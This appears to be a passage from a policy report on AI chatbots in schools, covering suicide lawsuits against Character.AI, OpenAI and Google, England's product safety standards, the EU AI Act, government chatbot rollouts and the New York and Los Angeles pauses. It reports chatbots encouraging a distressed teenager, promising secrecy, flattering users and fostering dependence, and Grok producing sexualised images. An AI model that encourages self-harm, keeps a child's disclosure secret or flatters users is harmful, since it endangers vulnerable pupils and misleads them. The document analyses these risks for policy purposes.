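Families have mostly sued technology companies rather than schools. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, including those alleging that the product's design was defective. The judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

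Other families filed three more suits against Character.AI and Google in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). The month before, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, had sued OpenAI over his suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further cases against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

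The Florida ruling showed that a family's claim that a chatbot was defectively designed can survive an early motion to dismiss. It left open what a safe design would be, how a family can prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, and whether a company that detects danger must warn anyone. OpenAI is contesting the last question in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A ruling for OpenAI would help model providers more than schools, because a provider does not have the kind of special relationship with a student that the court relied on in *Eisel*.

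None of these suits is against a school. Emma's case is the closest to the 11 p.m. example, and a news agency report called it the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on school laptops (The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's summary lists only Google and its parent company, Alphabet, as defendants, even though the family's lawyers say the school had misconfigured its alerts. The family may not have sued the school because of immunity, or because the school's software, unlike Google's, did send a warning.

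One of Emma's eight claims relies on California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. If the court considers that claim, the family will have to show that a feature of a search engine is a companion chatbot. A ruling in their favour would make it much easier to apply the law to a school's AI tutor.

Families have sued schools over monitoring itself. The students in Lawrence and the families in Tennessee and Marana all objected to what happened after software flagged a student. A district can face a negligence claim if it ignores an alert, or a claim over privacy, free speech or an arrest if it overreacts.

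### How a court might divide the blame

Responsibility for the boy's injuries would depend on where the chain broke.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encouraged him or promised secrecy | Model provider, vendor or both | The other company's instructions or model caused the reply |
| The filter missed a plain statement | Vendor | No filter catches everything |
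| The alert went to a former employee | District, or the vendor if its settings were confusing | Nobody knew the list was out of date |
| A counsellor read the alert and told nobody | District | Immunity, or professional judgement |

The vendor and the model provider would each have reasons to blame the other. The provider could add that it had no way to contact a parent. If one company is both vendor and provider, as Google is with Gemini, it can't shift the blame this way.

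The school's share should also depend on how much it controlled. Administrators have complained that Google did not let them turn off AI Mode in search. It would be unfair to blame Emma's school for a feature it could not remove, but the school did control its list of alert contacts. In November 2026 Google began turning its AI tools off by default for schools, though it still offers no AI-free version of its search. Parents from eight states sued Google in December to remove Gemini from its classroom products (Mion (2026), in *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*).

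Immunity can change who pays. Suppose a jury sets the boy's damages at $2 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the district, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the model provider. With a $100,000 limit like Maryland's in 1991, the district would pay $100,000 instead of $1 million. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the family would collect $1.1 million. In a state that lets a family recover the full amount from any defendant, the companies might also have to pay the remaining $900,000 of the district's share. Either way, the family's lawyer has good reason to concentrate on the companies.

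A contract can shift the cost again if the vendor promises to cover claims against the district or limits its own liability to a year's fees, about $64,000 for a district the size of Bend-La Pine. These terms normally bind only the companies and the district, so they would not limit what the boy could claim from the vendor.

Each party would need the transcript to prove its case. The model provider may never have kept it, and the vendor may have to delete it under a privacy contract, such as the one Microsoft and Anthropic signed with the teachers' unions. On the same day as a serious incident, the district should therefore tell the vendor in writing to preserve the conversation and the record of who received the alert and when.

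## Government standards and national rollouts outside the United States

England's Department for Education has published a more detailed list of what school chatbots should and should not do than any American state covered so far in this report. The list is not law, and no official body tests products against it before schools buy them. European Union law is binding, but its special rules for AI in education mostly don't cover ordinary tutoring chatbots. Some governments also supply chatbots to students. Estonia began with about 20,000 students, and El Salvador has announced a plan for more than a million.

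### What England expects of a product

The Department for Education first published its standards in January 2025. The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and mainly addresses companies that develop or sell AI products for schools. The department also holds these vendors responsible for the underlying model, even when another company provides it.

Filtering should be built into the product so that schools don't have to add their own. It should work throughout a conversation, adjust to the pupil's age and any special educational needs, and handle images, misspellings, abbreviations and other languages. It should also work on a pupil's own phone if they log in through a school account. A filter on the school's network can't do that, and much of the personal use that worries parents happens on phones at home.

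For **monitoring**, the product should record what pupils type and how it responds, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses a possible safeguarding problem. Before anyone can use the product, the vendor should collect and confirm contact details for the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection. This check would have helped only partly in Charlotte, where the alert allegedly went to a former employee, because the contact may have been correct when the school started using the product. The department expects vendors to keep the details current and make them easy to update, but sets no date for rechecking them.

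High-risk alerts should reach the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", which the school and the vendor choose. If they choose the next working morning, a boy who writes about suicide at 11 p.m. is no safer than he was in the American example.

Under the **security** standards, products should resist "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions. They should also give different users different permissions and install fixes promptly. Under the **privacy** standards, vendors should explain in language children understand what data they collect and where they process it, and should repeat the explanation periodically. They should also confirm that they have a lawful basis before using personal data to train models.

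A separate English standard on intellectual property is stricter. Pupils own the copyright in their essays, so a vendor that wants to train a model on an essay needs permission from the pupil's parent or guardian. The standard does not authorize schools to give this permission on a parent's behalf, whereas schools in the United States can often consent to data collection for parents.

**Design and testing** should involve a realistic range of users, including children where the product is for them, and the vendor should test every new version or model before release. The department also expects a risk assessment for each product and a formal way to complain about safety. But it sets no pass mark, so a vendor could claim that a filter works "effectively and reliably" whether it catches 90% or 99% of statements about suicide. This was a deliberate choice. The first version, the Department for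 Education's *Generative AI* (2025), explained that it concentrated on outcomes and did not prescribe how to reach them. Leaving the method open is sensible because filters improve quickly, but schools still need a number to compare products.

### Emotional development, mental health and manipulation

The January 2026 update added four sections, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. When announcing them, the Education Secretary cited high-profile cases that had drawn attention to a possible link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm (Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*). Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect what pupils said in a consultation on AI in education.

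The section on emotional development tells vendors not to make products seem like people. A chatbot should avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest a personality, and phrases such as "I think". It should not start conversations about personal matters, tell a pupil "You can trust me", or try to build a relationship. The one exception is role-play with a teaching purpose and a time limit. Kelly's simulated patient in Boulder Valley would qualify if it were clearly framed as an exercise, but Raina would not.

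Most general-purpose chatbots would also fail in their ordinary form because they constantly speak in the first person. Claude has a human first name as well. Davies suspected that many tools already in schools did not yet meet the new standards. That seems almost certain if vendors read the wording strictly.

Products should also have time limits that pupils cannot bypass, and a teacher who overrides a limit should record why. Products should report how long each pupil uses them and detect signs of dependence, such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session, or frequent talk about feelings and family. Teachers should see the level of each pupil's emotional engagement but not the pupil's words. This is a reasonable compromise when, for example, a pupil has told the assistant about her parents' divorce, although a teacher who sees a high level may well want to know the reason.

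Under the mental health section, a product should look for signs of distress that include

- mentions of suicide, self-harm, depression or paranoia;
- phrases of isolation such as "no one will help";
- sudden increases in requests for help, or in use at night;
- repeated refusal to end a session.

The assistant should respond in steps, from a link to a support page up to an alert to the safeguarding lead. It should always direct the pupil to a person and never suggest secrecy. The warning signs, which include use at night, go well beyond the explicit statements that filters catch most easily, and could help identify a lonely child who never types anything alarming. They will also lead to more false alarms, since use at night rises before exams. The department doesn't limit false alarms or ask vendors to publish how many occur.

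The department wants replies to be supportive but "non-validating and non-pathologising". It presumably means the chatbot should neither endorse a distorted belief nor diagnose an illness. But a vendor could read "non-validating" as a reason not to tell a child that divorce is hard, so an example of a good reply would have helped.

The manipulation section covers products for teachers as well as pupils. It bars flattery, false confidence, guilt, pressure to conform, and designs that keep people talking for the vendor's profit. One of its examples of flattery is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" Flattery is a safety concern because a chatbot that praises whatever users propose may praise a dangerous plan.

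Under the section on cognitive development, which is mostly about learning, products should give hints before answers and show a full solution only after a pupil has made a real attempt. They should also report how often pupils ask the software to do the work for them, which accounted for most of Securly's blocked conversations.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

The standards are not legally binding on vendors or schools, but vendors must obey the underlying laws, including data protection law, equality law and, for some services, the Online Safety Act 2023. That Act covers AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites, so a classroom tutor that does neither may fall outside it.

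All schools and colleges in England must also have regard to the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), as Phillipson (2026) told Parliament when she was Education Secretary. The department now revises this safeguarding guidance every year, and the current edition took effect on 1 September 2026. A school can depart from a recommendation in it, but needs a good reason.

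The guidance requires appropriate filtering and monitoring. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, schools must now review both at least once every academic year. A named member of the senior leadership team leads the review with the safeguarding lead and IT staff, and the school records its checks across devices and locations. SWGfL is a charity that sells safeguarding tools to schools, so it benefits when they take these duties seriously, but its account of the changes is straightforward. The guidance now also lists harmful conversations with chatbots and AI companions among the risks of online contact, alongside risks from people.

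SWGfL explains that the guidance refers schools to the department's product standards for help applying the filtering and monitoring rules to generative AI. A school that buys a chatbot below those standards has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it would struggle to show that its filtering was appropriate. The family of an injured pupil could also use the standards as evidence of what a careful school would have done. Under *Woodland v Essex*, the school might be liable even if a contractor was at fault.

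Schools also have to avoid blocking too much content. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) quotes the guidance's warning that "over blocking" can unreasonably restrict what children learn. An overly restricted chatbot could, for example, refuse to discuss suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*.

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, judges whether a school meets its safeguarding duties but does not test chatbots. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits filtering products, but it said in a statement included in Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation is no guarantee and does not cover monitoring. For most of the product standards, a school has only the vendor's assurance that a product complies.

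The EDDS Institute told MPs that this is a weakness of the whole system. After auditing ten education platforms, it argued that current checks rely on documents and do not test whether products are safe in real use, and it recommended independent audits of how systems behave. The institute does such audits itself and would presumably gain from the change, but AllHere's contract in Los Angeles shows that documents prove little if nobody tests the software.

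The UK government has moved slowly towards formal checks on classroom technology. During debate on a schools bill, it rejected amendments that would have introduced standards, and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for AI tools (5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*). It held a consultation in November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education plans to run the scheme itself, and that vendors may be legally required to take part if too few volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

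A week later an education minister, Paul Waugh, said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026)). The standards list "personal tutors and chatbots" as an ordinary use of AI in education, so his remark is consistent with them only if he meant general-purpose chatbots. Schools planning for next year would benefit from clarification. The government has separately announced a ban on "romantic" companion chatbots for everyone under 18 (Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026)), but schools are unlikely to have bought these.

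The product standards also leave a gap when platforms add new features, because they do not give parents an opt-in like Florida's. In April 2026 an MP asked whether schools and parents had to agree before platforms such as Google's made AI features available to primary pupils. Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, answered for the department that schools should carefully consider and assess any use of AI by pupils, and cited the product standards. Under those standards, developers should review a product's purpose when they add a feature and declare any change in how people will use it.

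### Whether EU law covers a tutoring chatbot

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, and leaves most others with light duties or none. Three parts of the Act could apply to a school chatbot.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover software that infers a mood from the content of written text. Schools can therefore lawfully use a filter that detects "no one will help" and alerts a counsellor, which is the kind of distress detection England asks for.

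A tutor with a voice mode probably breaks the ban if it judges from a pupil's tone that she is bored and changes the lesson. The vendor could rely on the safety exception if the tutor judges from her tone that she is in danger, although the Commission reads that exception narrowly. The safest design would turn her speech into text and analyze only the words.

The high-risk category covers four uses in education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A chatbot that explains fractions when a pupil asks does none of these. A tutor that marks the pupil's answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson probably falls under the second use, which includes using results to "steer the learning process". Many products sold as personalised tutors work this way. A vendor can argue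 that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system builds a profile of each pupil.

The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force and that the new date is 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education among the delayed uses. The duties were postponed because technical standards were not ready. That is fair to vendors, but a pupil who started a two-year course with an AI tutor in autumn 2025 could finish it before the duties begin.

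Even an AI tutor outside the high-risk category must make clear to pupils that they are dealing with a machine. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot that exploited a child's loneliness to keep her talking, though a regulator would have to prove the harm was likely.

Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller must assess the risks before it starts any processing of personal data that is likely to endanger people's rights. European regulators look for warning signs such as new technology, vulnerable people, large scale and sensitive information, and usually expect an assessment where two are present. A school chatbot shows at least two of these signs, because it is a new technology and its users are children, who count as vulnerable.

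In the assessment, the controller must describe what happens to the data and why, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to pupils, and set out how it will reduce them. If serious risks remain, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. The duty normally falls on the school or public authority, with help from the vendor. England kept almost the same rule after the UK left the EU.

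Regulators have enforced this in schools. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and classroom software, largely because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks. The authority later suspended the ban to give the municipality time to fix the problems. FERPA doesn't require a comparable assessment, which would have made Los Angeles record before launch which companies would receive each prompt. But the assessment covers how a system handles data and how that affects the child, so a controller can complete a good one without testing how the chatbot responds to a distressed student.

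### When the government is the supplier

Estonia, New South Wales, South Australia and El Salvador have each chosen a chatbot for their public schools. The four programmes differ greatly in size and in how much each government knew before expanding its programme. Liechtenstein ran a similar but tiny pilot.

| Programme | Who supplies it | Scale | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leap, Estonia | A public-private foundation, with OpenAI | About 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in the first year | Grades 10 and 11 at first, mostly aged 16 and 17 |
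| NSWEduChat, New South Wales | The state education department | All public schools, about 2,200 | Year 5 upwards, from about age 10 |
| EdChat, South Australia | The state education department, with Microsoft | 9,766 students in the trial, then all public high schools | High school, from about age 12 |
| Grok, El Salvador | xAI | A planned 1 million students in more than 5,000 schools | Every public school student |

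**Estonia** started AI Leap in September 2025 and planned to add vocational schools and tens of thousands more students a year later. The state and private donors share the cost. The main safeguards are the students' age and teacher training, and the programme has aimed for a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions instead of giving them answers. The students are old enough to have their own accounts, and many already had them, so the programme mostly replaces unsupervised use with use that schools can discuss.

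The University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to study the effect on learning. The study is more ambitious than anything an American district has attempted, but OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product, and the study covers learning rather than safety. It could find that a student improved in chemistry without detecting that the student confided in the tutor every night. Estonia also depends on a foreign company's decisions about a model it cannot inspect, much as Boulder Valley depended on OpenAI's decisions when the company added group chats.

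The **New South Wales** education department built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. It began a trial in 16 schools in 2024, extended it to about 50, and in October 2025 opened the tool to all public school students from Year 5 up. The chatbot keeps to schoolwork, answers with guiding questions, and runs in a system the department controls. Teachers in the trial reported that it saved them time, but that isn't evidence of how it responds to a worried ten-year-old. The state also chose a much lower starting age than Estonia. A government that sets its own age limit needs its own evidence for it, because it can't rely on a company's rule.

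**South Australia** tried EdChat for longer before expanding it, and published more about what students did. Microsoft's content filters check for hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. The department's usage review, described earlier, was not designed to find personal disclosures. The department was also assessing a product it had built and wanted to expand, and outsiders could not question the results before it announced the expansion. Without live monitoring, a student in trouble depends on the filter and on what the school does with the filter's warnings.

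**El Salvador** announced an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in December 2025. President Nayib Bukele and the company promised every public school student personal tutoring from xAI's chatbot, Grok, within two years. xAI's consumer terms set a minimum age of 13, but the promise includes much younger children. The partners said they would develop methods, datasets and frameworks for responsible use together, so they still had to work out most of the safeguards during the rollout. Because the plan includes datasets, parents have good reason to ask whether their children's conversations will be used to help build the product.

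The choice of model drew most of the criticism. In July 2025 Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI had given the consumer app a flirtatious animated companion. Within weeks of the agreement, X users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women and apparently of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Common Sense Media's testers then rated Grok among the worst chatbots they had assessed for child safety. A school version could have much stronger filters than the public one, but a company's record is some of the best evidence a buyer has before a trial, and xAI's was poor. England's standards would have ruled out using Grok in classrooms until xAI had shown that it could filter reliably.

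South Australia has the best evidence of the four, though it is still limited. Estonia has the most cautious age limit. El Salvador planned to reach the most children and had the weakest evidence.

### What a central buyer can demand, and what it puts at risk

A country or a large state can ask a vendor for a separate version of its product with its own age limit, storage within its borders, and advance notice of every new model with time to test it. It can pay engineers to read the prompts that leave the system, which nobody seems to have done in Los Angeles. It can also require the vendor to give usage data to independent researchers, and it can start in 16 schools and stop if the results are bad. A single district could ask for all this in a contract, but the vendor could easily decline, and no vendor will redesign a product for a district the size of Bend-La Pine.

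A government with this power may not use it. El Salvador's million students gave it bargaining power, but it announced the supplier before the safeguards. A president or minister who has publicly launched a chatbot also has a reason not to look for its faults or publish them.

England will face a version of this conflict. The department that plans to certify AI products is also planning an AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils, and a tutors' body fears that the tools will lack human oversight (Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). If the department runs the certification scheme itself, it will be judging products it has helped bring into schools, so an outside tester would be more convincing.

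Central buying also means one fault affects every school. Suppose a state's students have 2 million conversations a month and, at the rate assumed earlier, 1 in 2,000 contains a disclosure of self-harm, or 1,000 in total. A filter that catches 90% of them misses 100. If an update cuts detection to 60%, the filter misses 400, so staff never hear about 300 more disclosures. If 50 districts of equal size had each bought a different product, the same fault in one product would have caused only six more missed disclosures.

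But the single district would probably not notice, because its alerts would fall from about 18 a month to 12, which could easily happen by chance. The state's would fall from 900 to 600, and chance would hardly ever produce a drop that large. A central buyer can therefore find a bad update much sooner than a district can, provided that somebody checks the count every month and has the authority to restore the old version.

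## New York City and Los Angeles suspend students' use of generative AI

The two largest school districts in the United States stopped most of their students from using generative AI at school while several governments abroad were expanding their school chatbots. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year pause for nearly 600,000 students up to eighth grade. Later that day, Los Angeles disclosed that it had blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students.

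Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, notes that both districts had previously banned ChatGPT, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. By August 2023, the leaders of both districts viewed the tool more favorably.

### What New York paused and what it kept

New York's pause covers student-facing generative AI software from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade during the 2026–27 school year. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the affected students make up two-thirds of the city's enrolment, which leaves about 300,000 in high school. The city also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar general-purpose chatbots in every grade, including high school, according to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC.

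The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade. Hidalgo calls this the widest and least discussed part of the policy. The announcement doesn't define "companion chatbot", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a tutor with a name and a personality, such as MagicSchool's Raina.

High schools can apply to join one or more of five pilots. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out how long each student should spend on each tool.

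| Tool | What students do with it | Expected time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Maths practice with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | Up to 40 minutes |
| Playlab | Assignments in small purpose-built apps | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
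| Intel AI-Ready Schools | A semester-long project on a local problem | One class period |

At most 50,000 students can take part, in no more than five classes per school, and each student can join only one pilot. The actual number may be much lower. With 30 students to a class, a school could enrol 150, so more than 330 schools would have to fill every place to reach the limit.

A trained educator must directly supervise all use. This rule probably improves safety more than the choice of tools does, because a student who can open Edia only in class cannot tell it he wants to die at 11 p.m., when staff might not read the alert. The city has avoided that problem without having to improve any tool's filter.

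The pause also covers AI features in software that schools already had. Officials said they were disabling these features in 38 programs but had not named the programs when Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) appeared. Two days later, Hidalgo said more than 38 programs had been discontinued or altered, and named the reading program Amira and products from the publisher HMH.

Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work if the tool has passed the city's privacy review. They may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about students, such as promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may provide counselling or help in a crisis.

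The policy exempts assistive technology that a student receives under a disability plan, which the law requires the city to provide. English learners also keep tools they need, and students in career courses may use AI under supervision. The disability exemption is right, but it covers students who may need more protection. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, students with a disability plan were much more likely than others to talk to AI every week. The city doesn't describe any extra safety checks for the tools these students keep.

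New York City's checks on the other tools are also narrower than the announcement implies. The NYC Mayor's Office promises an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool and says the city will bar any that are not "mission-critical to learning". New York City Public Schools says the review a tool must pass before students use it currently covers only data privacy and security. The district says it will build the capacity to assess bias, fairness and teaching value, but it does not mention testing how a tool answers a child in distress. The five pilot tools have therefore passed a privacy review, but the city has published no safety test of any of them.

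### From the March guidance to the September pause

The city's position had been very different six months earlier. On 24 March New York City Public Schools (2026) released preliminary guidance on AI and invited comments until 8 May. The guidance sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*). Mills Rodrigo reports that nearly all student use fell under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Hidalgo says the guidance "restricted nothing", which is a little harsh because there was a red category, but fair about students' use of chatbots in class.

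Parents had been organising since the previous autumn. Before Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor, Haimson sent him a petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. It asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI, and to halt student-facing tools and tools that mine student data, including those built into a curriculum. Campaigners rallied outside City Hall in April. In June nearly 500 artists, writers and actors signed a letter to the mayor, which ArtDependence reprinted in *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026). A majority of the City Council also endorsed a pause.

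In late June the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, delayed the guidance and admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The district then paused software purchases over the summer. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for A.I. Caution, told the *New York Times* that the final policy exists because parents across the city spoke out. The sequence of events supports her, since no new study or incident seems to explain so large a change between March and September.

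The suspension is half as long as the campaigners had asked for and exempts high schools. Their coalition called the policy a "step in the right direction" but objected to the pilots, the light limits on staff and the lack of metrics for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the policy should also cover high school students because they are "extremely vulnerable". Samuels, however, told Education Week that the city must prepare older students for a world "where AI is already a part of their daily life".

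The surveys partly support Meijer, because most of the evidence on students confiding in chatbots comes from teenagers. But her point applies better to a general-purpose chatbot on a school laptop than to 15 minutes of supervised reading practice.

A new Technology in Schools Coalition will study the pause and the pilots, and is due in April 2027 to recommend what happens next. It will include students, parents, educators and union representatives. Its members also include Robert Carroll, a state legislator who has introduced a similar restriction, and Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC and wants high school students to have more time with AI.

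### The block in Los Angeles

Los Angeles announced its decision much more quietly than New York City. On 1 September, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) told families how they could help decide the question through a new school board committee on generative AI. At the committee's first meeting the next day, district staff said that the block on students' use was already in place.

The district's chief academic officer and its head of technology delivered the news, which surprised board members, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report excerpted in Syracuse University School of Education's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026). Parents from Schools Beyond Screens had come to ask for restrictions and had to rewrite their speeches on the spot, with one thanking the district instead.

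Los Angeles administrators therefore made the decision without a board vote. They may have had that authority, and a block that protects children does not need months of hearings. But they could lift the block the same way, and the public would again find out afterwards. New York's policy also came from its mayor and chancellor, but they had first published a draft, taken comments and withdrawn it.

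Before the block, Los Angeles students could use approved generative AI tools under the district's responsible use policy. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. The district had launched its own chatbot, Ed, with great publicity two and a half years earlier, but the block followed more directly from a campaign to limit screen use. Months before the block, the board had ended device use for the youngest students and capped screen time for the rest. The Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* describes months of pressure from Schools Beyond Screens, which has about 2,000 members in the area. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) also treats the block as part of this wider effort to limit computers in class.

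LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that software now blocks "all" generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets. That seems to have been too optimistic, because Google puts AI answers into its search results. Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, reports that Google announced in early November that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that the district said it was reviewing the announcement. Later that month Cohen (2026), in *Los Angeles Schools Block Google AI Features*, reported on a minor news site that the district had temporarily disabled Google's AI search summaries on school devices. If so, students could probably still see the summaries for much of the autumn. This gap matters because Emma's parents are suing Google over the chatbot in its search engine.

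The committee is due to send recommendations to the board by the end of the school year. It had not announced any by early December.

### The case for a five-year pause

Many of the campaigners in both cities want a much longer suspension. In April 2026 Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, published a statement calling for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI up to the end of high school. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts signed the statement. Clancy was one of the statement's five writers.

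Fairplay's statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), argues for precaution because children learn to think by struggling with hard tasks and learn to get along with people by dealing with them, and a chatbot can replace both. It says that nobody knows the long-term effects, and that companies are selling products to schools on their "potential" when they should have to show results first. It adds that no regulator checks the products beforehand and that some schools have given them to students without telling parents.

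Much of this fits what happened with Ed, and compulsory schooling strengthens the argument.

The statement is weaker where it treats harm as settled. It says that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests, even when the chatbot is designed not to give answers. Axios describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalised AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking. The statement also points out that Anthropic bars people under 18 from its own product while MagicSchool builds on Anthropic's model. A company can reasonably keep children out of its open consumer app and still let another firm build a restricted classroom tool on the same model, provided somebody tests that tool.

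Fairplay's conditions for ending the pause are also very demanding. A product would have to "demonstrate absolute safety", which no playground or chemistry lesson does. Fortune (2026) reports that the coalition wants a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing during the pause. That seems excessive, because the maker could fix the software and resubmit it. The statement's requests to governments are more practical. They include independent audits of existing products, a public register of what schools use, and a vetting process for new tools.

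A district that agrees can adopt Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), which expires after five years. The moratorium makes exceptions for disability law and for a student whose healthcare provider states in writing that a product is necessary to treat a health condition. An administrator can also allow a product that is "strictly necessary" for a defined curriculum objective that the class cannot meet without it. A chatbot used in a lesson on how chatbots make mistakes might qualify, but Edia and Quill would not, because schools taught algebra and close reading successfully before generative AI existed.

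Five years is a long time in a child's schooling. A student who entered sixth grade when the pause began would be about to enter eleventh when it ended. Evidence about classroom use would also be hard to gather if no classroom used the products. New York's arrangement is better in this respect because the pilots could show whether supervised use helps older students while younger ones wait. But that depends on a good evaluation, and the district says only that it is developing a "limited" one.

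### Home use, AI literacy and unequal access

The most common objection to a school ban is that students can still use AI at home. Los Angeles blocks generative AI only on its own devices, so students can still use it on their phones. Most teenagers who had encountered such a block told Common Sense Media that they kept using AI. When a student switches from a monitored classroom tool to a private ChatGPT account, teachers can no longer see the conversation, and staff lose any safety alerts the classroom tool provided.

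This is a real loss for a student who had been confiding in the school's tool, but there is no sign that most students did. Many were already using their own accounts alongside the school's. The reply also leaves out the question of responsibility. Parents choose, or at least permit, the apps on a child's phone, but the school chooses what goes on its laptops and has to answer for it. If a district cannot say whether its chatbot is safe, the fact that students have worse ones at home does not make it any safer.

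AI literacy is a separate problem. New York requires every high school student to take only two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks, even though more than four in five teenagers had used AI by June 2026, according to ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* (2026). Hidalgo found no such modules for younger grades in the announcement. Teachers can still show students that chatbots invent facts without giving each of them a chatbot, by putting a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and having the class find the error. New York allows teachers to lead a class from a shared screen, although it is unclear from the city's page whether they may use a chatbot that way with younger students.

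Some opponents of AI in schools distrust the literacy argument. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, a union of 117,000 educators, calls AI literacy a Trojan horse in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit gives members sample resolutions that local school committees can use to adopt a moratorium, an approval policy or both. The union also has its own interest in protecting teachers' jobs, which it openly acknowledges.

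Suspension may also harm poorer students more. Gallup found that students from lower-income households are more likely than others to get AI tools from school, and a family that pays for a good tutoring service can keep it during a ban. Students who can't pay still have free chatbots, but these come without a school privacy contract or a teacher who can read the chats. Fairplay argues that using AI in schools could itself disadvantage poorer students, because it expects schools with less money to put children in front of AI tutors while richer schools employ people.

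Both arguments depend on whether the tutors work. Taking away a chatbot that teaches fractions well hurts a child whose parents can't afford a replacement, but she loses little if it mostly supplies answers. The available research is inconclusive, and a district could learn more by testing its own product than by debating fairness in general.

Opinions on students' use of AI differ less by role than one might expect. ExcelinEd reports that about 60% of parents think it is better for students to use generative AI for schoolwork than not. It also cites a RAND study in which two-thirds of students believed that using AI more would harm their critical thinking. In Los Angeles, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among experts and students in October.

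### What has happened since September

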